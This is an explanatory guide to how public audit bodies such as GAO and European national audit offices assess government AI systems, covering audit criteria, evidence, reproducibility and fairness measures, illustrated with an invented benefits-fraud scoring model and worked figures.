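# How audit bodies evaluate government AI systems: criteria, evidence and reproducibility

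## What is an audit body, and what does it do when it audits an AI system?

A public audit body examines how government agencies spend money and carry out their duties, and reports the results to a legislature, senior officials or the public. Agencies now use artificial intelligence for work such as sorting benefit claims, so auditors have begun to examine AI systems too. Much of the method they developed for auditing budgets, contracts and public programmes also applies to AI.

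### Who the auditors are

A supreme audit institution is a country's national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the UK National Audit Office. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) describes these institutions as external to the bodies they examine and independent of them. They report their results to the legislature, which uses them to control the government. In some countries, including Spain, France and Morocco, the institution also has a court-like power to recover misused public funds.

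Most auditors can only recommend changes. For example, a Senate report called for a review of how the US Defense Department was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommended that the department's chief AI officer define roles and responsibilities for an internal forum on responsible AI and address workforce gaps. GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations, an order GAO has no power to give.

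US federal inspectors general audit and investigate the department or agency they work within, and they have legal protection from its managers. Federal law requires them to follow GAO's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, as GAO noted in an older edition. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) also lists state and local auditors among the users. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025.

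States and cities also have auditors, and several have begun to examine AI. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported in 2025 that the state had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). His office then audited New York City's AI governance. The city has its own comptroller, and the City Charter requires that office's audit bureau to report on its work to the mayor and council every year, as it did in the New York City Comptroller's *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations* (2025).

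A regulator does a different job from an audit body. It enforces rules on others and can often penalise those who break them. New York City's Local Law 144 involves a regulator, private auditors and a public auditor. Employers that use automated tools in hiring must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish it, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. Private auditors can audit the tools for a fee, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The state comptroller, a public auditor, audited the department's enforcement rather than the hiring tools, and in December 2025 called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

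A government can also hire an accounting firm to do public audit work, which GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (the Yellow Book) allow for. But the firm's questions and access come from a contract, whereas a public audit body's come from law.

### Three types of audit

The national offices have a world association, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which sets international standards. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) distinguishes three types of audit, which an auditor may combine:

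- In a financial audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether an agency's financial information is free from material misstatement, meaning error or fraud serious enough to influence a reader's decisions.
- In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether an activity follows the laws, policies, agreements or other rules that govern it.
- In a performance audit, the auditor judges whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and looks for the causes where it falls short.

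The American scheme differs slightly in that GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* treats compliance as one possible objective of a performance audit. GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards, the formal name of the Yellow Book.

In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the innovation lab of Norway's national audit office, writes that audits of AI are usually performance or compliance audits. Beckstrom adds that they also need elements of IT audit, because a model tends to sit inside a larger computer system. A financial auditor checks statements that the agency has prepared, whereas a performance auditor normally has no such document and has to do the measuring. With an AI system, that means first working out what to measure.

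### A model that scores claims

An invented benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and its staff have time to check only a few hundred for fraud. The agency uses a model to help choose which ones to check. All figures in this example are invented.

The model is built from training data, which consists of records of past claims, each marked with what staff found when they checked it. Software searches those records for patterns associated with fraud, such as several claimants sharing one bank account, and stores what it finds as numerical weights. The model consists of those weights and the formula that combines them. It gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100. A high score means that the claim resembles past fraudulent claims, but it doesn't show that the claim is fraudulent.

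The agency also sets a decision threshold, and the system flags any claim that scores at or above it. The agency never stops a payment on the score alone. A caseworker first opens the file, asks the claimant for documents if necessary, and decides.

An honest claim that the system flags is a false positive. A fraudulent claim that it fails to flag is a false negative. Suppose that 300 of the month's 10,000 claims are fraudulent:

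| Decision threshold | Claims flagged | Fraudulent claims flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 60 | 900 | 240 | 660 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 catches 40 more frauds and puts 360 more honest people through a check. The model is the same in both rows. Which row is better depends on what a missed fraud costs and how a check affects someone waiting for rent money, and an official has to decide. The threshold is part of the system's configuration, which is everything an agency sets when it puts a system to use. The configuration also includes business rules, local data, the model version and, if the system is a language model, the written instructions, or prompts.

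In practice, the last column would be the hardest to fill in. Staff find false positives by checking flagged claims, but they find false negatives only if they also check some of the claims the system let through. The training data can have the same gap, since past records show fraud only where somebody looked. Beckstrom warns that if developers test a model on the data they used to build it, its measured performance will most likely be too high and will then drop on new cases. The usual remedy is to keep some past claims out of training and test on those.

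### From criterion to recommendation

To reach a finding, an auditor first compares what an agency does with the audit criteria, which are requirements or expectations. INTOSAI's list of sources for these criteria runs from laws and regulations to best practices. GAO's *Requirements* sets out four elements of a finding: the criteria, the condition (the situation that exists), the cause of any gap between them, and the effect of that gap.

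At the invented agency, the criterion might be a written policy that requires staff to test the model's error rates again whenever they change the threshold. The condition is the auditor's finding that staff lowered the threshold from 70 to 60 in April and ran no test. The evidence for it might include the change log (the dated record of what was altered, by whom and why), the saved settings, interviews with staff and the auditor's own count of flagged claims. This evidence has to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant, valid and reliable). The effect is that 360 more honest claimants face a check every month, a burden that no one at the agency had weighed. The cause is that the policy doesn't assign the testing to anyone.

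To address the cause, the auditor recommends that a named official approve test results before any change takes effect. Only restoring the threshold to 70 would undo one change but leave the next one just as likely to go through unchecked. Under INTOSAI's principles, auditors discuss preliminary findings with the agency to confirm they are valid, and follow up after publication to see whether the agency has dealt with the problem.

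Many audits stop earlier in the chain. If the objective is only to establish the current state of a programme, GAO accepts a finding that consists of the condition alone. Other audits need a different comparison. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson from a training course for government auditors, describes the "impact finding", in which the auditor compares performance under a new programme with an estimate of performance without it. If staff at the benefits agency used to find 90 frauds in every 500 checks, and now find 200, the model's apparent contribution is 110 more frauds per 500 checks. The estimate is the weak point, because fraud may have risen in the meantime or the caseworkers may have got better at spotting it.

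### Repeating a result

Auditors have long redone other people's calculations, and INTOSAI includes recalculation and reperformance among the ordinary methods of obtaining evidence. With an AI system, repeating the work can mean several things that are worth distinguishing.

In a re-run, the auditor feeds stored inputs to the same model in the same configuration and checks whether it produces the recorded outputs again. For example, the auditor might run 10,000 claims from March through a benefits model again, using that month's settings, and compare the new scores with those on file.

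In a reproduction, the auditor recalculates a reported result, or rebuilds the model, from the agency's own data, code and records. For example, if an agency reported that 40% of the claims flagged in March were fraudulent, the auditor would recalculate that percentage from the case files.

In a replication, the auditor tests whether a finding holds with new data, at another agency or with an independently built test. For example, they might draw a fresh sample of claims from a neighbouring agency and check whether 40% of the flagged ones are fraudulent there too.

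Success at one of these guarantees little about the others. The re-run may reproduce every score exactly even though the 40% figure comes from a spreadsheet error, or the figure may be correct for March but not apply beyond it.

Readers from a scientific field may know the last two terms with their meanings swapped. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that different groups use the two words in opposite ways. Its own definitions are close to those above. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the opposite convention until 2020. ACM's *New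 Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match the wider research community but left the old badges as they were, so a "Results Replicated" badge from early 2020 means the same as "Results Reproduced" on a later paper. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also defines a third term, repeatability, which means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. This is close to a re-run, except that in an audit an outsider would want to repeat the computation, or at least watch.

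### Why AI strains ordinary audit

Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) point out in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* that supreme audit institutions developed their current standards and practices without AI in mind. This matters less for a management audit, in which auditors examine how an agency governs its AI, mainly through documents and interviews. According to Beckstrom, such work does not always require highly specialised knowledge. For example, an auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal for the system, or who will maintain the model once the consultants have left.

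Asking basic questions like these does turn up problems. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) describes a review that found unclear rules on AI in the state and no guidance on assessing its risks. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) covered a report in September that found that officials at the US tax agency, which uses AI in hundreds of ways, had in some cases not yet assessed the risks.

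The difficulty is greater in a system test, an audit procedure that examines or runs a particular AI system itself. An auditor can read an ordinary eligibility rule line by line. The auditor can also read a large model's weights, but doing so gives almost no idea why one claim scored 83 and another 41. Genaro-Moya and colleagues describe a "black box" whose content is unknown even to its programmers. That description fits a deep neural network, a model with many layers of calculation, much better than a short scoring formula, and agencies use both. When GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, it observed that overseers cannot always see the inputs and operations of these systems.

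Secrecy is a separate obstacle, since auditors can't check how even a simple formula works if they aren't allowed to see it. A company that sells a model may treat its code and training data as trade secrets. Brand and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that an agency buys from those it builds, and they name matters that concern a public buyer: adequate technical documentation, access to the supplier's data as well as the agency's own, and monitoring once the system is in use. An agency whose contract doesn't cover these matters may have very little to give auditors.

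IT auditors are used to systems that change, and GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* lists configuration management among the general controls over information systems. To judge whether a control worked, auditors check whether staff applied it consistently and at the relevant times throughout the period under review. An AI system gives them more changes to track. Developers may retrain the model on newer claims, a supplier may replace it, and the mix of claimants may shift even when nobody touches the software. Suppose managers at the invented agency approved the model in January, staff lowered the threshold in April and the developers installed a retrained version in July. An auditor who arrives in October can test the current system thoroughly and still not know why the agency flagged a particular claimant in March. To find out, the auditor would need the model, settings and data used in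 March, and the agency may have kept none of them.

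## Which criteria have audit bodies written for government AI, and where did they get them?

If the auditor at the hypothetical benefits agency obtains the model, settings and data from March, they can work out what the system did, but they need criteria to judge whether that was acceptable. Around 2020, auditors had few existing criteria to use. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that nobody had yet developed specific tools for auditing algorithms, so it wrote its own framework. GAO and a group of five European audit offices also wrote their own within months.

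### GAO's accountability framework

GAO published its framework in June 2021. It has 31 key practices under four principles:

- Governance has nine practices on how an agency manages its AI. For example, the agency should define who is responsible for the system and have a risk management plan specific to AI.
- Data has eight. The agency should document where its training data came from, and assess whether the data the system uses are reliable and representative.
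- Performance has nine. The agency should define metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", look for bias in the results and decide how staff will supervise the system.
- Monitoring has five. The agency should decide how much drift it will accept, and under what conditions it may extend the system to new places or purposes.

Drift comes in two forms. In data drift, the incoming cases stop resembling the training data, as when a factory closure brings the benefits agency many claimants of a kind it has rarely seen. In model drift, the relationship between the inputs and the predicted outcome changes. This could happen if people committing fraud stopped sharing bank accounts.

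The performance practices apply both to components and to the whole system. The model that scores claims is one component, and it could be accurate while the whole system performed badly, for instance if a business rule flagged every claim from one district regardless of its score.

GAO paired every practice with questions and audit procedures. The auditor usually collects documents first, then reviews them, then interviews people. Under the practice on traceability, an agency should document what its monitoring finds and what it does in response. One question is to what extent the agency documented how often and why it updated the system. The auditor collects monitoring results and change logs, checks whether staff followed the process and whether performance shifted over time, and asks those responsible whether any corrections helped. At the invented agency, these steps should reveal the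 April threshold change, because the log would show a new setting and the files would contain no test of it.

Most of this is management audit, but some procedures test the system itself. For example, the auditor assesses a component's performance by collecting the model and its code and running test cases through it.

To write the framework, GAO held a two-day forum in September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations, including federal and state auditors, software developers and civil liberties advocates. It also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications, 58 from a formal literature search and ten from recommendations. A practice counted as "key" only if two or more independent sources had stressed its importance for using AI. Staff also applied their own judgement and considered whether each practice was relevant to the Yellow Book and to the federal standards for internal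 control, which govern how agencies control their own operations.

The two-source rule kept out ideas that only one expert favoured, but two sources can agree on a practice that nobody has shown to work. The review of the draft was also less independent than it might have been, because GAO sent it to the forum's participants, who had helped to supply the practices, and to its in-house specialists. The literature search ended in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

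GAO acknowledged that its framework sets no acceptable level of performance and has no specific criteria for assessing privacy or cybersecurity risks, and that some of its practices will not apply to a given system.

### The joint white paper and the newer catalogue

In late 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper on auditing machine learning, which Beckstrom's article summarises. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, calls it the first internationally agreed paper of its kind in its own account, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The offices drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, on pilot audits of AI and on research.

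Audit bodies started with what tends to go wrong. The UK's National Audit Office describes three problems. Developers often focus on improving a numerical score and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will own the model may not tell the developers what they need, and can end up with a model that slows routine work. Agencies without in-house skills rely on outside firms, so they may take on a model without knowing how to maintain it or keep it within the law.

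The white paper has a catalogue of audit questions that address such risks. Some concern documentation, which Beckstrom says should ideally include well-organised code with comments, and records of the hardware and software used. Others concern the choice of model. An agency should be able to explain its choice, above all if the model is hard to interpret, and it helps if developers have tested the model against alternatives. For example, if a neural network caught 205 frauds in every 500 claims it flagged and a short scoring formula caught 200, a benefits agency would need a good reason to choose the neural network. A third group of questions concerns data minimisation, a principle of EU data protection law that an agency should use no more personal information than its purpose requires.

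The catalogue comes with a helper tool that, according to the Bundesrechnungshof, auditors can use to put together a questionnaire suited to a particular audit.

The five offices updated the white paper in 2023 and have since produced a newer catalogue and helper tool with Brazil's audit office. The National Audit Office lists six areas in the catalogue: governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation with monitoring. The newer catalogue covers AI systems in general, whereas the original paper dealt with machine learning, and the catalogue gives change control its own heading. The 2020 white paper already called for documentation of how an agency would maintain a model in production, but a maintenance plan gives little detail on who may lower a threshold or what they must test first.

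Both catalogues are partly for the agencies under audit. The National Audit Office wrote that the first one gave agencies "fair warning" of what auditors would look for, and it offers the newer one as a way to "avoid surprises at audit". An agency that knows the questions will write documents that answer them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes an argument by Power, a scholar of auditing, that an audit is "an active process of making things auditable". The resulting documents are often useful, since a change log records changes even if staff keep it only to please the auditors. The drawback is that staff could write a fairness policy and never apply it, and an auditor who read only the policy would be satisfied.

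### The Dutch framework and its Norwegian descendant

The Netherlands Court of Audit helped to write the white paper, but it also wanted a framework for simpler software, because most of the algorithms it found in Dutch central government were fairly simple and even a basic scoring formula can harm people. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, a system the government used to detect fraud, breached European law.

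The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021) is a spreadsheet that anyone can download. It has five headings, and much of the content comes from rules that already existed. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, explain where the team found it:

- For privacy, the team used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
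- For governance and accountability, and for general IT controls such as access rights and back-ups, frameworks were already available.
- For ethics, the team took guidelines from an expert group that the European Commission had set up, and linked them to concrete risks under the other headings.
- The model and data heading was the hardest to write, because most of the innovation in algorithms falls there.

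Lawyers, IT specialists and data scientists used words such as "bias" and "algorithm" differently, so in September 2020 the court and several government bodies brought thirty experts together to discuss terms and definitions. The court then tried the framework on three algorithms in use, ranging from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition, and was able to assess the risks of all three.

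The Netherlands Court of Audit also urged the cabinet to turn the framework into practical quality requirements for algorithms. That would give the criteria more force, because an agency can object that it never agreed to follow an auditor's framework but can hardly make that objection to a requirement from its own government.

The National Audit Office of Norway combined questions from the joint catalogue and the Dutch framework in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which is attached to its 2024 report to parliament, *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*. Auditors rate each answer low, medium or high (0, 0.5 or 1), then calculate a percentage for each ethical principle. The office calls the result an "activity level" rather than a grade, because a low rating may be good enough for some systems.

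An average like this can hide a serious failure. The framework has five questions on equal treatment that would apply to a model an agency built itself. If the benefits agency rated high on the four about its data and safeguards, but low on the fifth, whether the model and data actually discriminate, it would still score 80%. Readers should therefore look at the individual ratings before the total.

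### How the frameworks compare

The table sets out what auditors using each framework look for. The joint catalogues share a column.

| Topic | GAO | Joint catalogues | Netherlands Court of Audit | National Audit Office of Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Origin, reliability, choice of variables, representativeness | Separate data for building and testing; no more personal data than necessary | Data quality; lawful handling of personal data | Separate data for training and testing, and enough of it; legal basis for use |
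| Model | Catalogue of components; defined metrics; test results | Documented development; comparison with other models | How the agency develops, uses and maintains the model | Recorded reasons for design choices; comparison with other methods |
| Fairness | Whether performance differs between populations, and what the agency did about it | Similar treatment of different groups | Ethical guidelines linked to concrete risks such as bias | Bias in the data; discrimination by the model; safeguards |
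| Change control | Change logs; reasons for updates | A separate area in the newer catalogue | Model maintenance; general IT controls | Who authorises a change; whether staff assess its consequences first |
| Live operation | Monitoring plan; limits on drift; continuing usefulness | Maintenance plan in 2020; production monitoring in the newer catalogue | Access rights and back-ups | Monitoring of outputs; logs; response to faulty data |

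The frameworks agree on a good deal, but because they share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. GAO cited the European white paper when discussing unrepresentative data, testing a model with its own training data, and checking accuracy for each demographic group. The Dutch office co-wrote the white paper, and the Norwegian list combines two of the others.

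The criteria differ most in how readily an auditor can test a system against them. The Norwegian question about change management, for example, covers both authorisation and an assessment of consequences, so an auditor could check the April threshold change against it almost at once. GAO covers expansion more fully. Experts at its forum warned that a system that works in one region may perform poorly in another with a different population. The benefits agency would need to consider that before lending its model to a neighbour.

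Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 article on audit methods cited above, also carried out a desk study for INTOSAI. The study, *AI Auditing* (2026), reports finding no comprehensive and generally accepted framework for auditing AI in public institutions. It proposes one in which auditors score answers from 1 (poor or critical) to 5 (excellent).

### Four sources of criteria

Most questions in these frameworks are too general to support a finding by themselves. If the question is whether staff test the system "adequately", the auditor still has to define "adequately". The experts at GAO's forum said such definitions can come from law and regulatory guidance, established standards, and the agency's own controls, requirements and objectives. It helps to treat government policy separately from law, because a government can change policy without the legislature's approval.

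Law is the hardest source for an agency to dispute, even when the statute never mentions AI. Norway's Public Administration Act requires agencies to give reasons for individual decisions, including the rules and facts behind them. The National Audit Office of Norway derives from this the criterion that, where a decision relies on a model, someone must understand how the input led to the result well enough to give those reasons. Newer laws deal with AI directly. The EU's AI Act sets the duties of AI providers and users according to how risky the system is, and Brand and colleagues say that auditors must use the Act's risk categories wherever it applies. Auditors also have to check that a duty was in force during the period they are reviewing.

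Government policy tends to be more specific. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements for federal departments that use automated systems to make decisions. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it in use. Policy can change quickly, so an auditor should not hold a system from 2023 to a memorandum from 2025.

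Technical standards can supply detailed criteria. In 2020 the experts at GAO's forum suggested borrowing from established standards on cybersecurity and data privacy until ones for AI existed. They doubted that the standards of the time had enough detail on social and ethical questions, partly because people disagreed on the meaning of words such as fairness. Brand and colleagues consider ISO 42001, now the international standard on AI governance, as important as legislation, but an agency that follows a governance standard may still run a bad model.

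The agency's own objectives are often the most practical source of criteria. If managers at the benefits agency wrote that at least 35% of flagged claims should prove fraudulent, the auditor can count how many did, and the agency can hardly call the criterion unreasonable. But the agency may choose an easy target, or leave the objective so vague that no result could miss it. GAO's first key practice is that an agency should define clear goals, so the auditor can report the lack of a measurable goal as a finding in itself. To challenge an easy target, the auditor needs one of the other sources.

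### Making "fair" testable

Suppose the benefits agency's policy says only that "the system should be fair". An auditor can't test that until someone turns it into a criterion, which takes several decisions, each of which can change the audit's result.

The first decision is which groups the system should treat fairly relative to each other. Anti-discrimination law usually lists the characteristics that matter, and this example uses sex. The test is harder if the agency doesn't record the characteristic. For race and ethnicity, one expert at GAO's forum suggested using a person's surname and area to estimate the probability that they belong to a particular group, but this adds error.

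The National Audit Office of Norway describes several ways to measure fairness. To test group fairness, the auditor compares results for groups that ought to receive equal treatment, for example how often the system wrongly selects women and men for a check. Individual fairness requires similar results for similar cases, but it is difficult to say which cases are similar. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only one characteristic, such as sex, and sees whether the score changes. This test can miss indirect effects. If part-time work raises the score and more women than men work part-time, changing the entry for sex may not affect the score even though women get higher scores. For the same reason, removing sex from the data isn't enough to make the results fair.

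The Norwegian office uses group fairness because it is easy to relate to the law and easy to calculate. But even this leaves a choice of which error to count. Take the invented agency's results at a threshold of 70, with 300 false positives and 100 false negatives, and split them by sex:

| | Honest claims | Honest claims flagged | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
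| Women | 5,000 | 200 (4.0%) | 180 | 120 (67%) |
| Men | 4,700 | 100 (2.1%) | 120 | 80 (67%) |

The system is fair by one measure, because it catches fraud by women and men at the same rate, but an honest woman is almost twice as likely as an honest man to face a check. The National Audit Office of Norway notes that a system often can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which one matters here. The share of honest claims that the system flags is a sensible choice, since the main harm to claimants is an unnecessary check.

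It is also practical to measure. The agency doesn't know which unflagged claims are fraudulent, but so few are that the auditor can treat all unflagged claims as honest, and the rates stay at about 4.0% and 2.1%. The auditor can't use this shortcut to measure the share of fraud that the system catches, because that would require finding the frauds it missed.

The last decision is how large a difference to allow. Suppose the agency's policy sets the limit at 1.25 times. The criterion could read: "In each quarter, the share of honest claims that the system flags must be no more than 1.25 times as high for one sex as for the other. Staff must calculate both shares before any change to the threshold or model takes effect." If the quarter's figures resembled those in the table, the ratio would be about 1.9, well over the limit. If the system flagged honest women at the men's rate, about 94 fewer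 of them would face a check each month.

In a real audit, the auditor would have to take the 1.25 limit from law, policy or another source that the agency would find hard to reject. A breach would not settle whether the agency had discriminated, because Norwegian law, for example, forbids only unjustified differences in treatment, and the agency might have a justification.

The outcome the model is trained to predict may also be the wrong one. GAO describes a study of a US model that used health care spending as a measure of health care needs. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model underestimated their needs. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake if its training records counted every overpayment as fraud, including those caused by honest errors on a complicated form. If women made more of these errors because their claims were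 more complicated, the model would learn to flag their claims, and the table would count some of their honest claims as correctly detected fraud.

### What generative AI and agents add

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, fits these criteria less well. Brand and colleagues write that it needs a different audit method, and that auditors should focus on the application built on a large language model rather than the model itself. This makes sense for a public auditor because the agency usually has no control over how a supplier trained the model, but it does choose the task, the prompts, the documents the model can use and the checks on its output.

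The benefits agency might use a language model to summarise claimants' letters for caseworkers. There is no single correct summary, so the error rate needs a new definition, such as the share of summaries that omit or invent a fact that could affect the claim. Change control has to cover the supplier's updates to the model as well as the prompts, since a new sentence in a prompt can alter the output as much as a new threshold would. Existing frameworks offer some help. The National Audit Office of Norway, for instance, asks whether an agency that buys a system has agreed change management with the supplier.

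Concentrating on the application can leave the cause of a problem unknown. For example, tests of the application can reveal whether the summaries are worse for letters in imperfect English, but they may not show whether this is caused by the prompt or the underlying model. The agency may be able to fix only the prompt.

AI agents, which take a series of actions with little or no human input, need further criteria. Brand and colleagues discuss agents only as a tool that could help auditors manage documents, but auditors can extend the older criteria on human supervision to cover agents. GAO distinguishes systems in which a person makes the final decision, systems that a person monitors and can take over, and systems that act without any human override. At the benefits agency, a caseworker decides what to do about each flagged claim. If managers let an agent write to claimants, request documents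 and suspend payments to those who didn't reply, the kind of supervision would change, even if the scoring model stayed the same.

The auditor would then need criteria for the agent's actions as well as its accuracy. One might be that the agent can't suspend a payment without a named official's approval. Another might be that the agency logs every action in enough detail for staff to reverse it. The auditor can test both by checking the agent's permissions, and by picking a suspended payment and seeing who approved it.

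## How good must a system be to pass?

After defining "accurate" or "fair" in measurable terms, an auditor still needs a threshold for passing. GAO's framework sets neither this threshold nor the exact evaluation criteria, because many of these details depend on what a system is for. An error rate tolerable in software that sorts incoming post might be intolerable in software that can delay people's benefits.

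Auditors can also judge a system against a legal requirement, the agency's own target, the process the system replaced, or a simpler model. Whether the system passes may depend on which of these they use.

### What the law requires

A system that breaks the law fails, however much fraud it finds, but laws seldom specify how accurate a model must be. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* reports that the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General qualified the audit opinion on "regularity" (whether spending followed the rules that Parliament set) because of the level of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension. That opinion applies to the department's benefit spending as a whole, so an auditor can't use it to decide how many frauds one model ought to catch or how many honest claimants it may flag.

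Discrimination law comes closer to setting a standard, though it requires a justification rather than a number. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains the EU rule on indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. An agency can justify the practice if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. Performance therefore matters legally. A model that finds hardly any fraud is hard to call appropriate, and a model is hard to call necessary if another would find as much fraud with less effect on the group.

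### The agency's own target

The hypothetical benefits agency's target is for at least 35% of flagged claims to prove fraudulent. The system passes because 40% do when the threshold is 70.

The agency could have set the pass mark at 10%. A model that found only 50 frauds in 500 checks would then have passed, even though staff used to find 90 without a model.

Auditors may examine the target as well as the result. GAO's questions cover what justifies each metric, who is responsible for developing it, and whether the agency's goals reflect balanced priorities. Where an agency sets its own limits on drift, auditors check whether it based them on a risk assessment. They can ask officials why they chose a target such as 10%, and can report a finding if the officials' only reason was that the model was sure to meet it.

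I think this reply only partly works, because the auditor can show that 10% is unjustified without being able to show that 35% is right.

Some targets contain no number. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit. Advances help people pay their bills until their first regular payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the department retrains the model after "a significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment identifies disparities. The record has no figure for "significant". DWP may have one internally, since it withheld many technical details under freedom of information law. If it doesn't, staff could call almost any decline insignificant, and an auditor would be right to object.

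### Better than what?

The remaining yardsticks are comparisons, and the choice of comparison can change the verdict. Suppose the invented agency can choose its 500 monthly checks in four ways:

| How the agency chooses 500 claims | Frauds found | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 3% |
| Staff judgement, as before the model | 90 | 18% |
| A simple rule based on shared bank accounts and recent changes of address | 185 | 37% |
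| The model | 200 | 40% |

The model finds 110 more frauds than the old process, but a rule that any caseworker could explain to a claimant would have found 95 of them, so the model's own contribution is 15. Those 15 may justify a system that costs more and is harder to explain, but the agency should be able to say why. To compare the two fairly, the auditor would test the rule and the model on the same claims, none of them used to develop either, and allow each the same number of checks.

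A simpler alternative isn't necessarily safer. Holstege and colleagues studied an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to decide whose grants to check. It scored students only on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It still contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and this went unnoticed for more than ten years.

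Random selection is the easiest comparison to beat. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment that shares its title with the public record, says the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a randomised control group. At the invented agency, three times the random rate would be 45 frauds in 500 checks, half as many as staff found unaided. A multiple also doesn't show how many honest people face a check. If a model triples the random rate, 94 of every 100 people it sends for review are honest when 2% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, compared with 40 when 20% are.

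DWP's control group is still good evidence because it comes from the same period as the model's referrals, which avoids the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. DWP also mixes the control cases with the high-risk ones and doesn't tell reviewers which requests the model referred or what risk ratings they received. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes how examiners can rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know, and DWP's approach helps with this. An agency that shows its caseworkers the scores needs to test the caseworkers and the model together, because an accurate model can still lead to poor decisions.

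The process that DWP replaced required every Universal Credit claimant, rather than a random sample, to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. Checking everybody may well catch more fraud than any model, but DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and most of the recipients were presumably honest. The auditor therefore has to compare the burden on claimants and the cost as well as the fraud stopped. The model's burden on claimants looks light on DWP's figures. When staff approve a request that the model has referred, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approval.

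The savings also look small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. That is at most about £700 a request. The official said DWP's wider improvements in controls had prevented considerably more fraud. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an estimate of £4.4 million since May 2022. A model can be three times better than chance and still make little difference to a programme that pays out £0.8 billion a year. This model's value for money depends on what it costs to build and run.

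All of these comparisons eventually go out of date. One expert at GAO's forum said that a system trained on traffic patterns from 2019 might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic. GAO expects agencies to keep comparing a system with the alternatives and to decide what results would lead them to retire it.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A numerical limit on unfairness also depends on the measure it applies to, and simple arithmetic often prevents a system from satisfying every measure at once. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 urban claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 1,000 rural claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. (These rates are much higher than the invented agency's, to keep the numbers simple.) In both groups, the model catches 60% of the fraud, and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

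| Measure | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 120 of 240 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| Share of all claims flagged | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The model treats the groups equally on the first two measures but not on the others. An honest urban claimant is 2.25 times as likely to be checked as an honest rural one.

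This isn't a programming mistake. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud that the model catches and *r* the share of flags that are right, then:

share of honest claims flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

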